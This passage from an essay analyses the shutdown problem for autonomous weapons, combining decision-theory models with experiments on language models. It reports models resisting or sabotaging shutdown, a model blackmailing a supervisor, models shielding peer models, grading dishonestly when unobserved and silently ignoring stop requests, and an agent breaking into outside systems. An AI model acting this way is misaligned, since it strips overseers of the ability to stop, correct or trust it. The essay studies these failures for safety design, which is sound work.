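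Engineers might try to change the second assumption by giving the drone points for obeying a veto. If they give too few, the drone still scores higher by resisting, but if they give too many, it can earn points by flying at a school until the operator stops it. Soares and colleagues prove a general version of both results for a machine with a shutdown button.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed making the machine unsure of what people want. In their game, a machine is considering an action worth *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, but the machine has only a probability for each possible value. The machine's goal is to benefit the human, and it has three options. It can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action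 and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the machine off.

Acting is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over the machine's beliefs, so the best the machine can do without asking is max(E[*U*], 0). If it defers, a human who makes no mistakes allows the action only when *U* is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least *U* and at least 0. Its average must therefore be at least as large as both averages:

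E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*. The machine then has a reason to keep its off switch working, because the human uses the switch only when *U* is negative.

Suppose a drone has found a truck. It calculates a 90% chance that destroying the truck is worth +10 and a 10% chance that civilians are inside, which would make the attack worth −40.

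acting = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5

deferring = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Now suppose the operator gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the attack is good or bad:

deferring = 0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.1 × (−40) × *e* = 9 − 13*e*

If the link is reliable but the operator errs with probability *e*, deferring is worth 9 − 13*e*, which falls below 5 once *e* is above 4/13, or about 31%. If the operator is perfect but the link fails with probability *q*, and the drone treats silence as a refusal, deferring is worth 9(1 − *q*), which falls below 5 once *q* is above 4/9, or about 44%. If the operator can err and the link can fail, deferring is worth (1 − *q*)(9 − 13*e*).

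| Operator's error rate | Link failure rate | Deferring | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 9 | 5 |
| 15% | 0% | 7.1 | 5 |
| 0% | 30% | 6.3 | 5 |
| 15% | 30% | 4.9 | 5 |
| 40% | 0% | 3.8 | 5 |
| 0% | 50% | 4.5 | 5 |

A goal-directed machine would achieve its goal better by resisting a stop command if its operator errs 15% of the time and jamming cuts the link 30% of the time, but not if only one of these conditions holds.

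The drone's designers could instead have it treat silence as approval. Deferring is then worth 9(1 − *q*) + 5*q*, or 9 − 4*q*, which never falls below 5. The drone would always have a reason not to interfere with the link, but an enemy could prevent every veto by jamming the link. If silence means no, the drone needs a working link to get permission to attack, but it scores more by ignoring that rule when it expects heavy jamming.

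Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human who presses the switch for a reason with a lightning strike, which would shut the machine down whether or not its action was good. In this model, jamming is like lightning because it blocks good attacks as well as bad ones, so the silence gives the drone no information about the truck.

### When the machine is too sure

A more accurate weapon gains less by deferring to its operator. The operator in the earlier example catches 90% of wrong attacks but also stops 5% of right ones. With a 10% chance of civilians in the truck, deferring is worth 8.15 and acting is worth 5. With a 0.1% chance, deferring is worth 9.49 and acting is worth 9.95. Acting becomes the better choice when the chance of civilians falls below about 1.4%.

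Ignoring this operator gives better results on average if the 0.1% is correct, but that figure is the drone's own estimate. At the river crossing, a drone might calculate a 0.1% chance of civilians because its training never included villagers in army trucks. It would then have the least reason to defer to its operator just when the operator knew something important.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. When the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve, they derive a formula for the advantage of deferring over the best alternative:

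advantage = σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*

Here μ is the average of the machine's beliefs about *U* and σ² is their variance, a measure of its uncertainty. The term *r* is how quickly the human's chance of approving rises with *U*, and *c* is the chance that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The machine has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and the human is discerning, and more reason to go ahead or shut down without asking when it has a strong expectation about the result. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that when the human is fallible, a machine must have some uncertainty to leave its off switch alone.

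Designers cannot solve this by making a drone as uncertain as possible about what its commander values, because it would then be unable to choose sensible attacks to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes a machine less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

Even a very small rate of misleading answers can give a machine reason to act without asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if the user's answers are reliable. If the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by not asking. Neth points out that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying the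 right goal. If answers can be misleading, designers have to give the machine the right starting beliefs instead, which may be just as hard.

A machine might also listen to its operator without deferring. If it expects its operator to make errors, it might ask for an answer, treat it as one more piece of evidence and attack even if the answer is no. Neth adds that some machines might not even listen, because evidence can mislead. This could happen, for example, if they follow decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case.

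Even with a perfect operator, a machine might resist being stopped if it has information the operator lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant with a program that deletes files. The user can observe whether the computer runs the old or new operating system, and the assistant can observe which one the program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

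| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes only on the new system, and the average result is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-system programs without asking and asks only about new-system ones, even though this means bypassing a user who makes no mistakes. The result improves because a mistake with an old-system program does little harm, and the user can now infer from being asked that the program is for the new system.

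Garber and colleagues show that two obvious remedies, giving the human more information or giving the machine less, can sometimes make the machine defer less. The machine can always defer if it can pass on everything it has observed, but a drone often cannot do this over a weak radio link. The model also assumes that asking the human loses nothing. In the truck example, a delay that lost more than 4 points would make acting better than asking. In missile defence, a delay of seconds could be enough.

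A machine may also be uncertain about the wrong thing, such as how to achieve its aim rather than whether the aim is right. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure how. It would study which drugs work best, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Similarly, a drone whose only aim is to destroy military trucks could be unsure which trucks are military. It would have reason to defer to an operator who knew more about a truck, but not to one who wanted to stop the attack because of a ceasefire.

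### Machines that are indifferent to the button

Instead of making the stop button useful to the machine, designers could make it irrelevant. Soares and colleagues examine *utility indifference*, an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. The machine gets its normal score if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets a score for shutting down properly plus a correction:

correction = expected normal score without a press − expected shutdown score after a press

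Before any command arrives, the drone's expected score is then the same whether or not the operator stops it. If it is 7 points for flying on, it is also 7 for being stopped, so the drone gains nothing by blocking or provoking the command. The drone still shuts down when the command arrives, because the correction is fixed by then and only a proper shutdown earns the full shutdown score.

The drone also has no reason to keep the button working. If repairing its stop receiver would take a second away from its search, it would leave the receiver broken. If it launched smaller drones, it would not make even a slight effort to ensure that they obeyed stop commands. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible machine to preserve its operators' ability to stop it, and they think this failure is hard to fix because it follows from the balancing itself.

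Indifference can also reward a machine for arranging its own shutdown. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only when the coin landed heads, so the expected normal score without a press would be 10. The correction sets the score after a press to the same 10, so the machine gets 10 points however the coin lands. A drone with the same scoring could gain by planning to cross a boundary whenever it found no targets, so that its operator would stop it.

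*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses going further and making shutdown the machine's main goal. While the machine was too weak to reach its own switch, it would work on its other assigned task, but if it became powerful enough to escape control, it would turn itself off. Conitzer warns that it might do so destructively, or first create other powerful systems to make sure it stayed off. A weapon with this goal would be dangerous long before it could escape control, because a drone can get its operator to stop it just by threatening the wrong people.

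### Learning without learning to avoid the stop

A machine can also learn during training to avoid being stopped. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and adjusts its estimate of each action's value based on the reward that follows. If operators keep halting a drone before it reaches its target, the halted flights earn no reward. The software may then learn that flights earn more when the receiver that picks up the stop command is blocked.

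In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning methods that do not lead a machine to resist being stopped. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), reports that one common method, Q-learning, already has this property. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, even if an operator then forces a different one, so a halt does not lower the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually followed, so halts do affect its estimates, but a small change to the method fixes this.

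The result depends on limits on how often operators interrupt the machine, and it covers only what the machine learns from those interruptions. It would be useful in training and exercises, where operators stop drones often. But it gives a drone no reason to protect its stop receiver. A language-model agent that has never been interrupted could also work out that a stop will end its mission.

### Thornley's theorem and proposal

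In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thornley sets three requirements for a machine with a shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button, not try to cause or prevent a press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves theorems about why these requirements are hard to combine.

In one proof, the machine can leave its shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. If it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, it will reliably try to prevent one, and if it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to cause one. The proof assumes that the machine's preferences are consistent, that it plans by working backwards from later choices, and that it cares only about results and not about whether it tampered with the button. Most goals make a machine prefer one outcome or the other, so a competent machine will usually have a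 reason to interfere.

Thornley's proposed solution is to train machines to have preferences only between outcomes of the same length. A drone trained this way would prefer a good mission to a bad one of the same length, but would have no preference between a five-minute mission and a twenty-minute one, so it would have nothing to gain by delaying a shutdown. In 2026, Thornley, Cullen and colleagues reported that agents trained this way in simple grid games chose almost at random between short and long games, and collected coins efficiently however long the game lasted.

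In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this makes a machine much less useful. In some of the games, a button gives the agent more time. An ordinary agent learns to press it when the extra time lets it collect more coins, but Thornley's agent chooses at random, however many coins it could collect. A drone with such preferences might decide at random whether to save its battery for a longer search. If its training treated being shot down like any other early ending, it might not try to avoid enemy fire either.

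### How strong the case for resistance is

Thorstad also questions whether machines are as likely to resist as these arguments suggest. Even if staying on helps a machine reach one goal, the machine may have others, such as respecting what people want. Whether it resists then depends on how it weighs these goals against each other, which the general argument leaves out.

A request to stop can also change what a machine prefers. Thorstad's dog would like to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to, because its preference depends on whether Thorstad has said anything. Thornley's theorem describes a machine's preferences when nobody has asked it to stop. Once someone has, a machine that cares about human wishes may no longer be indifferent to tampering with the button. Even if it cares only about results, the request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. The off-switch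 game is based on the same idea.

Other arguments that a machine might resist being stopped rely on how many of its possible goals would favour staying on. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that a trained machine is equally likely to have learned any of the goals that fit its training. Most of those goals can favour staying on in a new situation, because staying on leaves more options open. Thorstad replies that training teaches machines general concepts, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that we can learn little about how any particular machine will behave from facts about most possible goals.

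These are good objections to the claim that any capable machine will resist being stopped. But Thorstad disputes the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, which a machine with any concern for people has strong reasons to avoid. A weapon without any such extreme goal can still ignore a stop order for ten seconds and kill the villagers in the trucks.

Thorstad's replies apply best to language-model agents, which have learned a lot about human wishes and been trained extensively to follow instructions. They apply less well to a drone that has learned only to maximise destroyed targets, because a veto gives it no information relevant to its score. But such a drone may be too simple to plan around its operator. The theory gives the most reason for concern about a weapon that combines a capable planner with a narrow score for destroying targets. Experiments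 are needed to determine whether current models resist being stopped in practice.

### The value of disobedience

A perfectly obedient weapon would also obey a criminal order or a thief with the right key. People sometimes prevent disasters by disobeying instructions, as Stanislav Petrov did when he was the officer on duty during the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. His instructions were to pass the warning on, and a machine built to pass on every warning would have reported an attack. Petrov told his superiors that the warning was false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He was guessing to some extent, but he was right. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warning.

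Petrov's case supports letting a machine refuse to start or assist an attack, but not letting it refuse to stop, because nobody was trying to stop Petrov from doing anything. Designers can grant the first permission without the second. A drone could be allowed to hold its fire when a tank crew surrenders, and still be required to break off any attack when its operator says so.

Permission to refuse would prevent only some crimes. In the WARBENCH tests, models that gave unlawful recommendations usually failed to identify that a legal constraint applied, so permission to refuse would not have helped in those cases. A commander who wants to shell a market could also describe it as an ammunition depot or choose a simpler weapon that cannot refuse. The enemy could exploit refusals, for instance by painting red crosses on its trucks. Still, a mistaken refusal usually means a missed target, which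 is less serious than the deaths a mistaken attack can cause.

The asymmetry is weaker for defensive weapons. If a traitor or an enemy with a stolen key orders a ship's missile defence to shut down during an attack, the crew could die if the system obeys. A system that assessed whether stop orders made sense might refuse that order, but it might also refuse a genuine one that its software classed as suspicious.

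*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found signs of a trade-off between resisting false stop orders and obeying genuine ones in language models working on computer tasks. When the researchers hid a false stop order in the data, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it in 26 of 32 trials and Qwen 3.8 27B in none. But Qwen also failed to obey genuine stop requests more often than any other model on the same set of tasks. Most models were more likely to obey genuine requests when they could check the sender's digital signature.

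A signature check cannot detect a thief who has the real key, so armies also have to limit what one key can do. Besides giving a drone separate keys for stopping and attacking, they could require two people's keys for an attack, so that a criminal officer could not launch one alone. For a ship's missile defence, where a false stop may be the greater danger, they might require two keys for a remote shutdown and give the crew a manual switch on board.

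## What AI models do when told to stop

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes more than 100,000 trials testing whether thirteen language models would allow a shutdown before finishing a task. Each model had to solve a list of simple maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a notice warned that the next request would shut the model down. If the model went ahead as instructed, it could not finish the task unless it interfered with the shutdown.

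According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction about it. This is not very surprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish the task and given them no reason to prefer shutdown. The trials with an instruction to allow shutdown are more informative. When that instruction was in the user's message, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the message said more clearly to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task, but in only 2% when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

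Schlatter and colleagues found, to their surprise, that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Developers use the system prompt for standing instructions, and it is supposed to take priority over anything the user types. Across all the trials with an explicit instruction not to interfere, the highest rate of interference was 97%. An army would naturally put a drone's permanent duty to stop in the system prompt and send each mission as a later message, but that arrangement worked worse in these tests. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that even a firm instruction is only one more consideration for the model to weigh.

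Thorstad points out that one model, Grok 4, accounted for much of the resistance, and he reads most of the other results as evidence against a widespread problem. That reading is fair for GPT-5 and o3 when the instruction was in the user's message, but a little generous overall, since OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in 23% of trials when the instruction was in the system prompt.

### A robot with a red button

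Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a similar test with a robot dog. A language model used the robot's camera to steer it on patrol around a room. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action. In 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this behaviour less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

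Ten trials are enough to show that the behaviour can occur outside a simulation, but too few to give more than a very rough estimate of how often it does. The 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 10 runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate on the physical robot were 52%, as in the simulation, three or fewer cases in ten trials would occur about 14% of the time. The physical trials are therefore poor evidence that models comply more often when they control a real machine.

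In both experiments, the model had access to the software that carried out the shutdown. A weapon with a separate stop receiver, wired directly to the motors, would leave the model much less to interfere with.

### Conflicting instructions

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their answers, proposed unclear instructions as a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The user had asked the model to finish the maths problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, without making clear which request took priority. In the team's version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle.

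The team then told three models that shutdown took priority and that they should comply by continuing to request problems. Thorstad reports that resistance fell to zero. It stayed there even when the team added that it would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one, a condition in which a survival drive should have been most visible. A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated part of the work on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with the original wording and in none of 100 with DeepMind's wording.

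This is good evidence that unclear priorities caused most of the resistance in the maths test, but it does not show that clear priorities always prevent resistance. Even with no resistance in 100 trials, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Grok 4, a model the DeepMind team did not test, still sometimes resisted under Schlatter and colleagues' firmest wording.

Critics also replied that the explanation does not remove the original worry, because a model that blocks a shutdown to finish a task is doing what Omohundro's argument predicts. On this view, developers have to think of each case and write a clear instruction for it. The DeepMind researchers accept that their wording might fail elsewhere. But the problem is much easier if people can set a model's priorities in plain language than if the model brings its own goals to every task, and the maths test gives little reason to think that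 it does.

Other experiments suggest that agents also resist being stopped for reasons besides conflicting instructions. In *SurvAIval* (2026), agents that acted to preserve themselves or something else gave varied reasons. What would happen to the agent itself came up most often (37%), followed by the task (30%) and concern for other people (19%). In one scenario, the researchers asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents were also at least as protective of an ordinary tool due to be removed to cut costs as they were of themselves (64% against 51%). A model's stated reason does not establish its motive, but these changes in behaviour are consistent with the reasons the agents gave.

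### A mission and a duty to stop

Commanders mostly need to stop a weapon in the middle of its mission, so the stop command normally conflicts with the mission. The DeepMind team's models all complied when the shutdown request came after the task, but commanders have little reason to stop a drone that has already finished.

If the DeepMind team is right, armies can do a lot to make a model obey a stop command by writing its orders well. They can state that a stop command outranks the mission, define exactly what stopping means (break off the dive, climb, return) and test that wording on the model they will use. A rule such as "stop if ordered, unless this endangers the mission" would restore the conflict between the stop command and the mission.

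Military orders may also make models more likely to resist shutdown. In an Anthropic test, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind researchers later found that such behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed the goal's importance, and that it almost vanished without that language. The researchers added that businesses almost never write such prompts. But officers do tell subordinates to hold a bridge whatever happens, and a language model may receive the same order.

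In the clinic case, the drones at the river crossing are protecting a brigade while it withdraws, so stopping all eight could expose friendly soldiers. An agent with no concern for its own survival might still keep going after a stop order to protect those soldiers. It might be right about the danger to them but wrong about who is in the trucks.

### Interrupting newer models at work

Biyani and colleagues tested seven newer models in October 2026. Their method, ShutdownMod, inserts a stop request into the record of a task already under way, then lets the model check the sender's digital signature before responding. They used 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three sources (software bug fixes, command-line work and real conversations with developers). They tested each model on all of these with six kinds of stop request at ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests.

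Most models stopped nearly every time. Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of the bug-fixing tests, 1.4% of the developer conversations and 3.6% of the command-line tests. The table gives the command-line results and those from earlier runs in which the request arrived as plain text that the model could not verify.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check |
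|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

Ignoring an unverified request can be sensible because an attacker might have written it, so the right-hand column partly measures caution. The risk that at least one drone ignores a stop command also grows with fleet size. If each of eight drones independently ignored stop commands as often as GPT-5.6-Sol did in these tests, at least one would fly on after about 26% of fleet-wide stop commands without a signature check, and about 2% with one.

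In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted its finished work. In the command-line tests, the models' most common stated reason for not stopping was that the request seemed suspicious, though they had rarely checked the signature when they gave this reason.

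The wording of the request mattered as well. Models were least likely to resist when the message said the requesting team had cancelled the task, probably because this left nothing to finish. A warning that the model had used 95% of its budget and must stop had the opposite effect in some cases. Kimi K3 responded to one such warning by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A drone's planner might similarly attack sooner after receiving the message "battery low, break off". "Mission cancelled" looks like a better stop message than "stop now", provided the mission has actually been cancelled.

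Without the signature check, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. An operator who waits for a refusal would miss most failures, so the console should check whether the drone has turned away.

These rates are far below those in the maths test, but the two experiments measured different things. Biyani and colleagues blocked any further commands and gave the models no shutdown mechanism to interfere with. A model that persuaded its operator never to send a stop request would have scored as fully compliant. The bug-fixing and command-line tests were also easy to recognise. Two other language models, acting as judges, rated the probability that those transcripts came from an evaluation at about 0.95 and 0.98 on average. The developer conversations scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 the judges gave transcripts of real use. Since a single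 sentence about testing changed the models' answers to Chupilkin's war questions, the developer conversations provide the most useful results of the three.

A model can also receive a stop message and keep working. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, told agents to halt while they were checking a server's health. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, stopped in none of 40 runs. They never mentioned the message when it came at the end of a command's output. When it came as a separate message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs with the same setup, so the failure depends on the model. Ending the run through the surrounding program, which doesn't require the model to comply, worked in all 120 attempts.

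The two OpenAI models withdrew before starting a task more reliably than they stopped partway through one. When the server displayed a login notice barring AI agents, GPT-4o mini withdrew every time, but it never stopped mid-task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not follow this pattern, since it withdrew at most 75% of the time. If a weapon's software behaved like the OpenAI models, commanders could control it more dependably by withholding permission to begin an attack than by ordering it to end one.

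There is little evidence from real use. *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an internal OpenAI model working as a researcher's assistant that learned from a chat that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart but decided against it, left handover notes and warned the researcher. After the researcher supplied a missing access key, it moved itself to the new environment. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not class this as misalignment but said that planning for shutdown could make other incidents worse. According to the evaluator METR, agents in a July 2026 OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation went well beyond what their overseers had allowed and broke into an outside company's systems.

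### Models that protect other models

Davidovic expects that armies would need one AI system to supervise another. In 2026, computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested such an arrangement. Jeremy Kahn reports that they asked seven models to grade another model's work or manage its files, in scenarios where doing the job faithfully would get the other model shut down. Nobody told the models to prevent the shutdown, and the prompts did not stress the importance of any goal.

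All seven models sometimes protected the other model. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 99.7% of trials in one scenario, where the record showed that the two had worked well together. Some models graded honestly only when there was reason to think people were watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly and refused the task. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present, compared with 1% when it was alone.

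Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford reported similar results in the autumn. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports that agents assigned to monitor a partner and switch it off if necessary tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases. They did so more often when more agents took part and when the shutdown seemed more final. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026) gives nearly the same figure but describes the agents as sabotaging their own shutdown.

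Dawn Song, who led the Californian study, says her team does not know what causes the behaviour. Possibilities include role-playing, patterns in the training text and safety training that taught models too broad an idea of harm. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports the objection that such "loyalty" may be statistical mimicry of human behaviour. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute prefers to say that "models are just doing weird things". The Stuttgart and Oxford researchers attribute the behaviour to patterns in the training data.

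These objections matter more for what people should believe about AI systems than for how an army should arrange its controls. A supervisor that doesn't switch off a faulty drone has failed, whether it acted from loyalty or imitation. If it fails in 38% of cases, it catches at most 62% of the faults that people miss, and perhaps fewer if both systems run on the same model and misread the same scene. A simple program that compares a drone's position with a boundary has no concept of a colleague, so it can't spare a faulty drone out of loyalty or imitation.

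### Which weapons the experiments bear on

Most autonomous weapons in service do not use language models. The Harpy's seeker, the Patriot's classification software and the terminal guidance on Ukrainian drones have no internal model of an operator or of being switched off, so they cannot plan around a stop command. They can fail to stop for other reasons, but a shutdown test on GPT-5 provides no evidence about whether they will.

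The experiments are much more relevant to planning and battle management, where armies are starting to use language-model agents. Such an agent might rank targets, divide tasks among drones or turn a commander's sentence into flight commands, as the models did in Ramos Silva and Burke's trials. Like the agents in these tests, it can continue its task after reading a message telling it to stop.

Even there, the percentages do not apply directly. Thorstad notes that the maths test involved no significant harm, and Biyani and colleagues tested only software work. A military developer could train a model specifically to obey stop commands and run thousands of trials on a narrow set of missions. Newer models may also be better at stopping. Grok 4.6 nearly always stopped in Biyani and colleagues' tests, though those tests were easier than the test Grok 4 had failed.

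War also adds difficulties that the experiments mostly lacked. Enemies send false commands, so a model has more reason to suspect a genuine one. A drone that flies without a communications link would need a small model, perhaps closer in size to Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the worst command-line results with a signature check. Results from one small model are weak evidence about the others, but an army would still have to test the model it plans to use.

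Stopping a planning agent may also leave its earlier orders in force. Suppose an agent has sent six drones towards a depot when a ceasefire begins. If the agent obeys and shuts down at once, the drones may still attack, with nothing left running to recall them. The commander needs either an agent that recalls the drones before it stops or a separate way to reach them. A test that measures only whether the agent stopped would count the shutdown as a success even if the drones went on to attack.

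## Limits that work without contact with an operator

When no message can reach a weapon, only its onboard limits can stop it. A commander has to set these limits before launch, and most of them depend on something other than a radio link.

| Limit | What it needs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Sensors that can distinguish the permitted type from everything else | Decoys, and civilians using the same kind of object |
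| Area (geofence) | A trustworthy position | False satellite signals, navigation drift |
| Duration or expiring authorisation | A trustworthy clock | A falsified clock, or an operator who renews without checking |
| Fuel and ammunition | Nothing, once loaded | Resupply, or a very large load |
| Self-destruction | A working timer, fuze and explosive | Damage, faulty parts, difficult ground |
| Self-deactivation | A battery that runs down | Explosive that can still go off without the battery |
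| Hardware interlock | A physical condition that software cannot imitate | One fault that satisfies every condition at once |

### Target type, area and duration

A limit on target type works best where nothing else resembles the target. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written for the Washington think tank CNAS, former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work gives the example of CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979. Its sonar ignored surface ships and listened only for submarines. There were no civilians at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were, so the risk of attacking the wrong target was very low.

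On land, the same limit is much weaker. An army truck, for example, has the same shape whether it carries soldiers or villagers. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study by the peace research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross, warns that technical features such as heat, weight and shape are not enough to identify a lawful target, because people and objects can gain or lose legal protection from one moment to the next.

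Commanders can compensate for the lack of contact by limiting the area a weapon searches and how long it searches. The LOCAAS, an American weapon designed to hunt missile launchers, could fly out 70 miles and then search a box of 62 square miles (about 160 km²) for anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to CNAS, leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially in larger areas or on longer searches. A data link would have helped, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

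A rough calculation shows how much a smaller search area reduces the risk of a mistaken attack. Suppose harmless vehicles that the software would mistake for a launcher are scattered at random, averaging one per 50 km². A box of 160 km² then contains about three on average, and the chance that it contains none is only 4%. For a box of 5 km², that chance is 90%. A longer search adds to the risk because more vehicles drive into the box.

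Boulanin and colleagues also recommend controlling who is in the area, for instance with barriers and warnings on land or an exclusion zone at sea. They see a greater need for strict limits on the weapon itself where the enemy may jam its link to the operator.

### Geofences and position

A geofence can fail if the drone's estimate of its own position is wrong. If false satellite signals shift that estimate by 3 km, the drone can attack a target up to 3 km outside the fence while its software calculates that the target is inside.

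A drone can navigate without satellites by using its own motion sensors, but small errors add up. If the error can grow by one metre a second, the drone may be 600 metres from its estimated position after ten minutes. To keep it inside a square 4 km on each side, engineers would have to set the fence 600 metres inside every edge, leaving a square 2.8 km on each side, about half the original area. Matching camera images to a map can correct the drift if the ground has enough recognisable features.

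The fence has to apply to the target as well as the drone, because a drone inside the fence can still fire a missile at a target outside it.

### Permission that runs out

An expiring authorisation lets a drone attack only for a set time after its last renewal. Jamming can keep an attack going by blocking a stop command, but if it also blocks the renewal, permission to attack expires and the drone follows its lost-link behaviour, such as returning home.

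A drone that flies at 30 metres a second with a 60-second permission can travel at most 1.8 km after contact ends:

30 m/s × 60 s = 1,800 m

It could be anywhere in a circle of that radius, which covers about 10 km².

If the console tries to renew the permission every 10 seconds, the permission lapses only after six failures in a row. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds 70% of the time, the chance of six straight failures is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. At a 20% success rate, it is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A longer permission makes a lapse less likely but lets the drone travel further.

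| Length of permission | Furthest travel after contact ends | Chance that every renewal fails (70% success) | Chance that every renewal fails (20% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.9 km | 2.7% | 51% |
| 60 seconds | 1.8 km | 0.07% | 26% |
| 2 minutes | 3.6 km | under 0.0001% | 7% |
| 5 minutes | 9 km | practically 0 | 0.1% |

These figures are for a single permission period, and the risk of a lapse is higher over a whole mission. A 20-minute mission has 120 renewal attempts, and a 60-second permission lapses after six consecutive failures. If each attempt has a 70% chance of success, the chance of at least one lapse during the mission is about 6%. At 20%, a lapse is almost certain.

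Real jamming makes long runs of failures much more common, because an attempt is likely to fail if the previous one did. Suppose a jammer blocks every message 30% of the time, in stretches much longer than a minute, and none the rest of the time. The average success rate is still 70%, but the chance that six attempts in a row fail rises to nearly 30%, about 400 times what it would be if each attempt failed independently. A commander could make each permission last 30 minutes so that it outlasts the jamming, but the drone could then fly 54 km with nobody able to stop it.

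No length of permission avoids this trade-off, so the choice should depend on how serious each kind of mistake would be. A short permission makes sense over a town, where a wrong attack could kill many people. A longer one may be reasonable over open sea with few civilian ships.

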